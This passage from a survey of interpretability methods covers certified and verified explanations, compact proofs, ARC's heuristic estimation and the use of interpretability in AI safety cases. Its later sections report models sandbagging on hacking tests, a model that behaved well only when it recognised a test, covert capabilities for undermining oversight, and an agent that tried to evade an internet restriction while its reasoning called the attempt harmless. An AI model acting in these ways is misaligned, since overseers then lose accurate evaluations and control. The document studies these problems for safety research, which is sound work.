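The number of queries grows so fast because the user wants to catch every possible response, however rare. It stops growing if the user asks only how often something happens.

Jin and colleagues apply this idea to explanations that select a set of features. In one of their examples, an image model recognises a loggerhead sea turtle in a photograph, and LIME selects patches that are enough for the model to give the same answer when the rest is masked. But revealing just three more patches changes the answer to "coral reef".

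An explanation is *hard stable* at radius $r$ if revealing up to $r$ further features never changes the prediction. In their experiments an image has 196 patches and the explanation contains 49 of them. There are about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three of the remaining 147, and about $10^{15}$ ways to reveal up to ten. *Soft stability* instead measures the share of these ways that leave the prediction unchanged, which Jin and colleagues call the stability rate. One estimates it by trying $N$ of them at random. To get within $a$ of the true rate, with a chance of failure of at most $q$, it is enough to take

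$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/q)}{2a^2}.$$

For $a = q = 0.1$ this gives 150 samples. If the prediction stays the same for 135 of them, the user can be 90% confident that the true rate is at least 80%. For $a = q = 0.01$ it gives about 26,500. Neither figure depends on the size of the model or the number of features.

A high stability rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that revealing one particular patch always changes the prediction. A random choice of up to three patches includes that patch only about 2% of the time, so the stability rate is about 98%, but anyone who knows about the patch can change the prediction at will. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are statistical and may not be enough in some high-stakes situations. They also offer a certificate for hard stability, which needs only 22 samples at the same settings and requires the prediction to stay the same in all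 of them. The name is misleading because the certificate still allows up to 10% of the possible additions to change the prediction.

The method was tested on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and about 10,700 tweets. For the image models, LIME and SHAP selected more stable sets than gradient-based methods did, and every explanation method beat random selection. For RoBERTa, a language model, the differences between the explanation methods were less clear.

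An earlier method, MuS, gives a true guarantee of hard stability, but for a different model. That model averages the classifier's output over many copies of the input, each of which keeps each feature with probability $\lambda$. Revealing one more feature affects only the copies that keep it, so each class probability changes by at most $\lambda$. The gap between the top two classes therefore shrinks by at most $2\lambda$ per feature. With $\lambda = 0.25$ and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, one extra feature can't change the prediction, but two might. No explanation can have a certified radius above $1/(2\lambda)$, which is 2 here.

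A smaller $\lambda$ would give larger radii, but the averaged classifier then receives so little of each input that its accuracy drops substantially. Milder averaging, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, reduces accuracy only slightly and often raises the stability rate, but it cannot certify a radius above 1.

Stability is weak evidence of what the model relied on. A model that gave every photograph the same label would have a stability rate of 100% for any set of patches. The rate also measures agreement with the model's prediction for the selected patches alone, which can differ from its prediction for the whole photograph.

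### Certificates for single pixels

Attribution maps for images often change when someone adds noise too faint to see, even if the prediction stays the same. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) certifies which parts of a map will survive such changes. The method marks each pixel as important if its score is in the top $K$% and unimportant otherwise. It then adds random noise to the image 100 times, recomputes the map each time, and keeps a pixel's mark only if it is the same in more than a fraction $\tau$ of those maps. It abstains on the remaining pixels.

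Someone who alters the image slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a mark with more than a share $\tau$ of the votes keeps its majority for every change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(0.75) \approx 0.67$ means that 75% of a normal distribution lies below 0.67 standard deviations above its mean. Anani and colleagues use $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, which gives a radius of 0.10. The votes come from a sample, so the certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

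A radius of 0.10 is small. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), a radius of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel or 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. A radius of 0.10 allows a tenth of that, which is about 25 levels in one pixel or less than one level in each of 1,000.

Enlarging the radius by adding noise degrades the model's performance, so the map increasingly describes how the model handles images it can barely recognise. Enlarging it by raising $\tau$ requires more samples. The researchers could certify nothing at $\tau = 0.95$ with 100 samples. A mark with a true share of exactly 95% would win all 100 votes about 0.6% of the time, so even a unanimous vote can't establish a higher share with 99.9% confidence.

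Smoothing works for networks of any size because it only requires running them. The researchers tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers. For maps computed at the input pixels, integrated gradients and most other gradient-based methods had almost no certifiable pixels. Two methods did much better: RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network by fixed rules.

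Some of the most stable maps were useless. When Anani and colleagues applied the plain gradient to the last layer of the ResNet-18 network, they could certify nearly every pixel, because the map was almost the same grid pattern for every image. They then gave the network a composite of four photographs and asked for an explanation of one class. The gradient did no better than chance at marking the right photograph. A certificate shows that a pixel's mark will survive small changes to the image, but not that the mark reflects anything the model uses.

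### Proofs from a verifier

A verifier can cover every input in a region without trying them one by one, but it needs the model's weights. It calculates bounds on the output over the whole region. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases according to which of the network's units are on or off.

This makes it possible to compute abductive explanations for networks, usually in a restricted form where the features outside the explanation may vary only within a fixed distance of their actual values, instead of taking any value. As with decision trees, the algorithm goes through the features one at a time, but here it frees a feature only if the verifier proves that the prediction stays the same when that feature varies along with those already freed.

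Features that can each be freed safely on their own can't always be freed together, so one can't save time by checking each separately and freeing all those that pass. If a model approves an applicant who has either of two qualifications, and the applicant has both, either one can vary without changing the decision, but not both together. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far each feature could push the output towards another class, and frees a batch of features if their bounds add up to too little to change the prediction. Because the bounds are cautious, the method may keep some features that it could have freed, and an exact verifier can then free these.

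On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, FAME with this final step fixed 114 of 784 pixels on average and took 34 seconds per image. VeriX+, the leading earlier method, fixed 160 and took 57 seconds. On one of the four networks, which classified traffic signs, FAME's explanations were slightly larger than VeriX+'s (333 pixels against 313), although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller.

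The largest networks in this line of work have about 230,000 units and 17 million parameters. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report that the standard approach took over seven hours per small colour photograph on such a network. The verifier often ran out of time while checking a feature, and the algorithm then had to keep that feature in the explanation. For one handwritten digit, the explanation covered a large part of the image.

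Their alternative sorts the features into three groups: those the verifier proves safe to vary, those for which it finds a change that alters the prediction, and those that remain unknown. It took under two hours per photograph. For digits, it left an average of 207 pixels in the second group and 249 unknown. They tested only three images of each kind on this network. The unknown features may vary while the algorithm checks later ones, which makes it easier to find a change that alters the prediction. If the verifier runs out of time on one feature, a later feature that would have been proved safe can therefore end up in the second group.

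These networks are small by current standards. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the supposed carry variable, has more than 450 times as many parameters. De Palma and colleagues also used networks that their developers had trained to be easy to verify.

A verified explanation guarantees that the prediction cannot change as long as the fixed pixels keep their values and the others stay within the allowed distance. But the explanation depends on how large that distance is. If no change within that distance can alter the prediction, the algorithm frees every pixel and the explanation is empty, even though the network used the image. Boumazouza and colleagues left such images out of their averages. A prediction can also have several valid explanations, and the order in which the algorithm goes through the pixels affects which one it finds. None of these explanations shows how the network combines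 the pixels it needs.

Developers can make the proofs much easier by choosing a different kind of model. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models that add up the outputs of many small networks, each of which sees a single feature. The verifier can then work out separately how far each feature could lower the total. Suppose the total is 1 above the threshold for approval, and five features could lower it by at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The first three can vary together, because they lower the total by at most 0.6, but adding the fourth could lower it by 1.2. The last two features are therefore the smallest possible explanation. For general networks, finding the smallest explanation can take exponentially many calls to the verifier.

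### Guarantees for most inputs

When a proof is infeasible, a user can look for a set of features that preserves the prediction for, say, 95% of inputs instead of all of them. Anchors, a method from 2018, searches for such sets by sampling. To check a single set, the user fixes its features, draws the others at random and counts how often the prediction stays the same. The sample-size formula for soft stability also applies here, so 150 draws estimate this frequency to within 0.1 with 90% confidence. If the user compares 1,000 candidate sets and keeps the best, each needs about 500 draws for the same overall confidence.

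Finding a good set is harder than checking one, because adding a feature can make a set worse. In the earlier OR example, when $x_2$ is fixed at 0, the share of inputs that keep the prediction falls from 75% to 50%. An algorithm that drops features one at a time can therefore stop even though dropping several at once would have worked.

As with Shapley values, the result depends on whether the user draws the other features independently or from real data. Bassan and colleagues show that sampling can mislead even for additive models, where a user can plot each feature's contribution on its own. In their credit-scoring example, the sampled points missed a dip in one feature's curve deep enough to reverse the decision.

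## What can be proved from a model's internals?

Someone who understands how a network works can prove facts about its behaviour with far less computation than trying every input would take. So far, researchers have managed this only for very small networks. The verified explanations in the previous section covered changes near one input and did not describe the network's method. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an account of a network's method to prove a guarantee about its accuracy over all inputs.

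### A program that cannot overstate accuracy

Gross and colleagues write a program $C$ that reads a network's weights and returns a number. They then prove that, for every network $f$ with the same architecture,

$$C(f) \le \text{accuracy of } f.$$

The explanation guides the design of the program, such as which cases to check and which parts of the network to approximate. But the inequality holds even if the network works in some other way, so a wrong explanation leads to a low number, perhaps 0, but never to a false guarantee. The length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes. A program that always returns 0 gives a short but useless proof, while one that tries every input gives the exact accuracy but takes a very large number of steps. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher number, or both.

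The test case is a small transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. The 151 networks trained for the study had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

The networks solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so a 20 gets roughly 20,000 times as much attention as a 12. The task is hardest when the largest numbers are close together. Given 19, 19, 19 and 20, the network gives the 20 only about 53% of its attention.

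The network has 16.8 million possible inputs. Because attention takes a weighted average, a proof only has to check sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the network is right on every such sequence made from an input's numbers, with the same largest and last number, it is also right on that input. Proofs that need less computation bound parts of the network separately instead of checking all these combinations.

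| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without the averaging trick described below | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Also simplify the path that bypasses attention | 63.3% | 2 million |
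| The same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification leaves out | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The averaging trick shows how a little knowledge of the network can improve a bound. Suppose one part contributes $-10y$ to the right answer's lead and another contributes $10y + z/10$, where $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1. The total is never below 0, but adding the parts' separate minimums gives $-10$, because the first minimum occurs at $y = 1$ and the second at $y = 0$. Moving the second part's average over $z$, which is $10y + 0.05$, into the first part changes the minimums to $0.05$ and $-0.05$, so the bound is exactly 0. This works well when the second part depends mostly on $y$, which a researcher learns by studying the network.

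The savings in computation grow with the length of the input. Going from four numbers to ten would multiply the operations in the second proof in the table by about six, and the operations needed to try every input by more than 100 billion.

The guarantees are loose, however. An accuracy bound of 95.3% allows about 790,000 wrong answers, whereas a typical network makes about 13,000. A proof like this could show that a network usually works, but not that a particular kind of failure is rare.

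### Small errors that add up

An explanation never accounts for every weight. The part it leaves out looks like noise, and a proof has to assume that this noise does as much damage as possible. Gross and colleagues call this assumption a *pessimal ablation*. The usual test of an explanation instead replaces the unexplained parts with zeros or averages.

The worst case can be much worse than what actually happens. If 10,000 independent errors of 0.01 are equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum is typically about 1, but a proof based only on their size has to allow for a sum of 100.

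The transformer's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each with one dominant pattern. When the researchers kept only that pattern in each matrix and bounded the four leftovers separately, the guarantee became useless. According to Gross's slides for a 2024 talk at the Topos Institute, the exact value of one error term was about 1.8, while the bound computed one matrix at a time was about 97.

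More layers make this worse. If each layer could triple an error in the worst case, ten layers could multiply it by about 59,000. The slides list this exponential growth as an open problem, and list fine-tuning the model, sampling, and heuristic arguments as possible ways to deal with noise. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise fails to build up in real networks, in which case better explanations alone won't solve the problem.

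In a follow-up, *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) met the same difficulty in a larger network. They studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Unlike the networks that find the largest number, these contain a layer of 512 rectified linear units, which earlier explanations had treated as a black box. Yip and colleagues found that the units approximate the area under a curve. Each unit contributes one rectangle, and the total is largest for the correct answer.

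From the weights, they computed a bound on the error of this approximation in time proportional to the number of units plus the number of possible answers. For the four frequencies that their main network uses, the bounds were between 48% and 70% of the average size of the area, compared with actual errors of 3% to 5%. The bounds are loose because neighbouring rectangles that are too wide and too narrow partly cancel, and the researchers found no cheap way to take account of this. The bounds also cover only this step of the computation, not the accuracy of the whole network. (Anyone can check the accuracy directly, since there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers.)

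Trying to write a proof improved the explanation because the researchers had to work out what the black box was doing. Gross and colleagues had reported no new insight of this kind from their own proofs. Of the 151 networks trained with different random seeds, 100 matched the explanation's basic pattern in every unit.

### Circuits with a certificate

Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the activations outside it, often at zero, and checking on a sample of inputs that the network's output hardly changes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the sample with a proof. The researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then ask a verifier whether any input in a region makes the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. If there is none, then

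$$\|f_C(z) - f(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region},$$

where $f_C$ is the circuit. The region consists of all images within a small distance of a few sample images.

For a second certificate, the image stays fixed and the activations outside the circuit may take any values that the network could produce for some image in the region. Setting these activations to zero instead would be arbitrary and may put the network in a state that no image produces.

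The search for a circuit works like the search for a verified explanation, but it removes network components instead of freeing features. The components were single neurons for the handwritten-digit task and convolutional filters for the other tasks. The table covers the first certificate, with 100 circuits per method for each task.

| Task | Circuits found by sampling that match throughout the region | Average size, sampling | Average size, with proof | Average time, with proof |
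|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than half a second per circuit. All the circuits found with proof match throughout the region, because the algorithm never accepts a removal without a proof. The whole network would also pass, so it is more informative that these circuits are only slightly larger than those found by sampling. Results for the second certificate were similar. Between 33% and 63% of ordinary circuits passed, and finding a certified one took between 3 and 90 minutes on average.

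A circuit can be "minimal" in several senses. Suppose six components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ is XOR, and the network outputs the XOR of all six, which equals $x_2$. The first three components form a valid circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it, so it is *locally minimal*. But removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a valid circuit. The pair $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$ is *subset-minimal*, because neither component is a valid circuit alone. The first component alone is *cardinally minimal*, meaning that no valid circuit is smaller. The weakest sense is *quasi-minimal*, which requires only that the circuit have at least one component whose removal breaks it.

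Removing components one at a time yields a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. This provably holds when a circuit has to pass both certificates together, the region for activations outside the circuit includes the region for the inputs, and the network can produce any mixture of activations that it can produce separately. The last condition is demanding, because a mixture of activations from two images may not correspond to any image.

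One way to search for the smallest valid circuit is to identify groups of components from which every valid circuit must include at least one. The size of the smallest set that includes a member of every group is then a lower limit on circuit size. Using groups of up to three components, this method found some circuits that were exactly as small as the limit, which proves that no smaller circuit is valid in those cases.

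These certificates apply only near the chosen images. A circuit found for one batch of images may behave differently from the network on others, and there may be more than one smallest circuit.

### Why the impossibility theorems allow this

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to a program that reads the weights, because such a program can distinguish two models that have the same attribution.

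Suppose a program must certify that a network's accuracy is at least 90%. If the program never overstates accuracy, it never certifies a network that falls short, so its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity may still be poor. For the same typical network that finds the largest of four numbers, the proof that gives a lower bound of 95.3% certifies the property, and the one that gives 70.2% doesn't. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that the property is absent. A certificate remains valid even if the program fails on most networks.

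The guarantee also doesn't depend on the explanation being unique. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two published explanations of the same network that contradict each other. If researchers turned each into a valid program, both bounds would be true and a user could take the higher one. A tight bound would suggest that an explanation captures much of what the network does, but wouldn't prove that the network works as the explanation describes.

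The complexity results don't rule out such a proof either, since a developer needs one for only a single network. The explanation doesn't have to match the network exactly, because the proof includes a bound on the error. The developer does have to define the property and the inputs mathematically, which is easy for "outputs the largest of four numbers" but not for most claims about the safety of a language model.

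### Estimates without proof

If worst-case noise ruins the proofs, one alternative is to estimate its typical effect. This is the idea behind *heuristic arguments*, a research programme at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC wants to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically, even when such behaviour is too rare to appear in any test.

A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason they are not. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of the catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Sampling whole outcomes would take about $10^{18}$ trials to establish this, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. But if one hidden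 cause triggers all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it is made without assuming that a network's behaviour on untested inputs resembles its behaviour on tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs, a mechanistic estimator uses those hundred outputs and estimates the rest from the network's structure.

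The main result so far concerns networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of such a network when its inputs are normally distributed, without running it on any input. For a single rectified linear unit this is simple. If the number $Z$ that enters the unit is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the unit's average output is

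$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, Z)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma.$$

Each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input is again roughly normal. Layer by layer, the method tracks means, variances and correlations, along with higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution.

For a network with $n$ units per layer and a fixed number of layers, the method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a typical error $\varepsilon$, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, while sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers networks whose units compute polynomials, but experiments with rectified linear units gave similar results. At a width of 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient in networks with four. With eight,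 the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

The method's advantage over sampling is largest for rare events. It estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%, using about as much arithmetic as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually include no cases of the event.

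An estimate gives weaker assurance than a proof. If the root-mean-square error over random networks is $\varepsilon$, at most 1% of those networks can have an error above $10\varepsilon$, but the bound doesn't identify which ones. A trained network isn't a random draw, so even this guarantee doesn't apply to it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) acknowledges that an estimator of this kind could perform terribly if its assumptions are false. ARC thinks any such failure has a reason, which someone could supply to the estimator as advice, but the estimate remains wrong until someone finds that reason.

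ARC plans to collect this advice by watching a network train, partly because the finished weights might be too scrambled for anyone to learn from them how the network works. The advice could be as long and unreadable as the network itself, and the estimator would not check it. A developer who relied on the estimate would therefore have to trust the process that produced the advice.

The method doesn't yet work for trained networks. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), training can make specific higher-order statistics important, and the current algorithm would miss them. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the final weights are trained. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods on random networks,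 describes trained networks as challenging even when tiny.

### How far this is from deployed models

The transformer that finds the largest of four numbers has about 8,300 parameters, and the one that adds modulo 59 has about 200,000. A random network with four hidden layers of 256 units has about 330,000. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) refers to current models with trillions of parameters, at least three million times as many as the random network. The certified circuits come from standard benchmark networks for verifiers, and verifiers still can't handle state-of-the-art models.

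The proof that guarantees 95.3% takes a number of steps roughly proportional to $v^3k^2$, where $v$ is the vocabulary size and $k$ is the input length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and an input of 1,000 tokens, that is about $10^{20}$, which is within reach of a large computer cluster, so computation may not be the main obstacle. But the proof works only for a one-layer network on a task whose right answers have a simple definition. For a deployed model, developers have neither an explanation as complete as the one this proof relies on nor a way to stop the error bounds growing from layer to layer.

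Estimates avoid the second problem but still require the explanation. Christiano writes that nobody can use an analysis of how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it solves randomly generated mathematics problems, though anyone can measure the rate. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

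## What do safety cases ask of interpretability evidence?

Interpretability evidence in a safety case is mostly meant to show that something is absent, such as a hidden ability or an objective that testing missed. Since nobody can yet prove such an absence from a deployed model's weights, developers use evidence from inside the model to support arguments that rest mainly on its behaviour. How good that evidence has to be depends on the kind of argument.

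### Inability, control and trustworthiness

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of safety argument. The developer can claim that the system can't cause a certain harm (*inability*), that it could but safeguards prevent it (*control*), or that it could but won't (*trustworthiness*). Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe a fourth kind for much more powerful systems, in which people defer to AI advisers that have proved credible. According to Feakins and colleagues, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since used Clymer and colleagues' framework to build templates for inability and control arguments.

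Barrett and colleagues' main example is an inability argument about cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim has two parts, that the system wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Poor results on hacking tests support these claims only if the model performed as well as it could, so a developer has a reason to examine the model's internals for signs that it recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed.

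A control argument requires monitors that catch bad actions, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the whole model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the agents' work, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. A probe can be useful in a control argument even if no one knows why it works, provided that someone has measured how often it catches realistic bad actions.

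Trustworthiness arguments require the most from interpretability, because behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden objective. In 2024 Anthropic sketched three possible safety arguments for models that might be capable of sabotage, one based on interpretability, one on control, and one on an analysis of what the training process rewards.

Feakins and colleagues argue that most safety cases for AI start too late. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it survived testing. They argue that AI developers, by contrast, tend to call a system safe because they couldn't find anything wrong with it at deployment. The same objection applies to a post-hoc explanation if the developer produces it only at the end, although researchers can also examine a model's internals during training and change their approach.

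### How sure does each step have to be?

A safety case with many steps needs each one to be very reliable. Barrett and colleagues studied a small fragment of the cyber argument with seven components, all of which have to hold. If the components are independent, a confidence of 99.3% in each gives

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.952,$$

or about 95% overall. Adding up the doubts gives nearly the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%. With 95% confidence in each component, the overall confidence would be only about 70%. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about future events, and a full safety case has many more than seven components.

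Suppose one component is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. The developer's other evidence leaves a 10% chance that it has one, and an interpretability tool that never raises a false alarm finds nothing. If the tool misses 6.3% of hidden objectives, the remaining chance is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.063}{0.1 \times 0.063 + 0.9} \approx 0.007.$$

The tool therefore has to catch about 94% of hidden objectives to give 99.3% confidence. To measure that rate, researchers need models they know have hidden objectives. They can train hidden objectives into models on purpose, but these may be easier to detect than objectives that models acquire by accident.

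A developer can strengthen the case for a claim by supporting it with several different arguments. If two arguments are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. Independence is a strong assumption for two tools that read the same activations, since they could fail in the same cases, as SHAP and integrated gradients do.

Reviewers look for *defeaters*, reasons that would undermine a step in the argument if they were true. Barrett and colleagues recommend including people from outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws. The developer can then decide which defeaters to investigate first by weighing how much each would damage the argument, how likely it is to be true and how much work it would take to resolve. Barrett and colleagues also propose asking a panel of language models to estimate the probabilities, which makes the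 estimates easier to reproduce, though they can still be wrong.

### From 0% to 8%

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how an interpretability finding can fit into such an argument. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's interpretability team found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the measured rate rose to about 8%.

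| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the situations tested, the model would misbehave about 8% of the time if it didn't suspect a test. |
| Argument | Subtracting the direction makes the model less aware of the test and changes nothing else that affects its conduct. |
| Evidence | The measured rate was 0% before the subtraction and about 8% after it. |

Both halves of the argument have a possible defeater. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher than 8%. The direction might represent something else as well, such as general caution, so the true rate could be lower. Subtracting random directions of the same length would show how much any disturbance of that size raises the rate. It wouldn't show that this direction represents only test awareness, since a direction can change a model's output for reasons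 unrelated to its label, as the supposed carry variable did.

The finding is more useful for defeating a safety claim than for supporting one. A developer who had claimed that the model was safe because it scored 0% would have to withdraw or repair that claim, even if 8% is a poor estimate. If the rate had stayed at 0%, the developer would have learned much less, because the researchers might have subtracted the wrong direction.

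### What carries Anthropic's argument?

*Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic published in August, argues in eight claims that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophic misalignment. None of the claims is about interpretability, although Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a model's internal computations. A computation counts as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. The definition, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), gives "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist" as one route to full understanding. A model that schemes without any visible effect on its output would still meet the definition.

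Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across a broad range of inputs, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each of these,

$$\text{risk} = \text{probability} \times \text{expected harm if it occurs} \times \text{share of harm not prevented}.$$

Most of the claims are reasons to think that one of these factors is small. They draw on alignment tests, monitoring of internal use and experience with earlier models.

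The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. This claim isn't about any one factor, but most of the others depend on it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post, explains that the absence of suspicious plans in models' transcripts is evidence that they have none if they can't plan in secret, but shows little if they can. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

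The evidence for inability is that the models did badly on tests of reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. Mowshowitz points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise such tests, though evidence from a tool that translates activations into text is somewhat reassuring. Interpretability here helps guard against one defeater of the inability argument, but it isn't the main evidence that the models have good objectives. In a risk summary for an earlier preview model, Anthropic likewise wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence.

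*Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the same tool also helped Anthropic interpret an incident in which an agent tried to get around a restriction on internet access. The agent's written reasoning described the attempt as harmless, but Anthropic concluded from the translated activations that the agent was deliberately looking for a way past the restriction. The agent's actions also supported this conclusion, so it didn't depend on the translation alone.

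Taken at face value, the claims imply a very low risk, but Anthropic rated it as low rather than very low because its uncertainty had increased. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated the risk from the company's models as very low but not fully negligible.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They give less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They call the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld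 from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report, so METR didn't check the interpretability results against the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

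METR agrees because of an inability argument, which weakens as models improve, and there are already signs of this. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released after the period the risk report covers, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

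### Translating activations into text

Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 describes a change of focus for Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. This proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey considers translating activations into text more tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in its production monitors, but the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

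*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these tools. It consists of two copies of the language model under study, one trained to turn an activation into a written description and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

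The reward doesn't require the description to be true. If the second copy doesn't use a sentence, that sentence can be false without making the reconstruction worse. Training could also give a word a private meaning shared by the two copies, though the usual meaning is more likely because both start out as ordinary language models. A good reconstruction is therefore evidence that the description as a whole carries information about the activation, but not that any particular sentence is true.

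In tests on three Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. For example, the descriptions revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from context. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they showed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed these cases by independent methods. AI agents given the tool also did better than agents using the baseline methods at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

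In each of these cases, the tool found something that was there. A safety case that cites a clean result also needs an estimate of how often the tool misses something, and neither good reconstruction nor success on chosen examples provides one.

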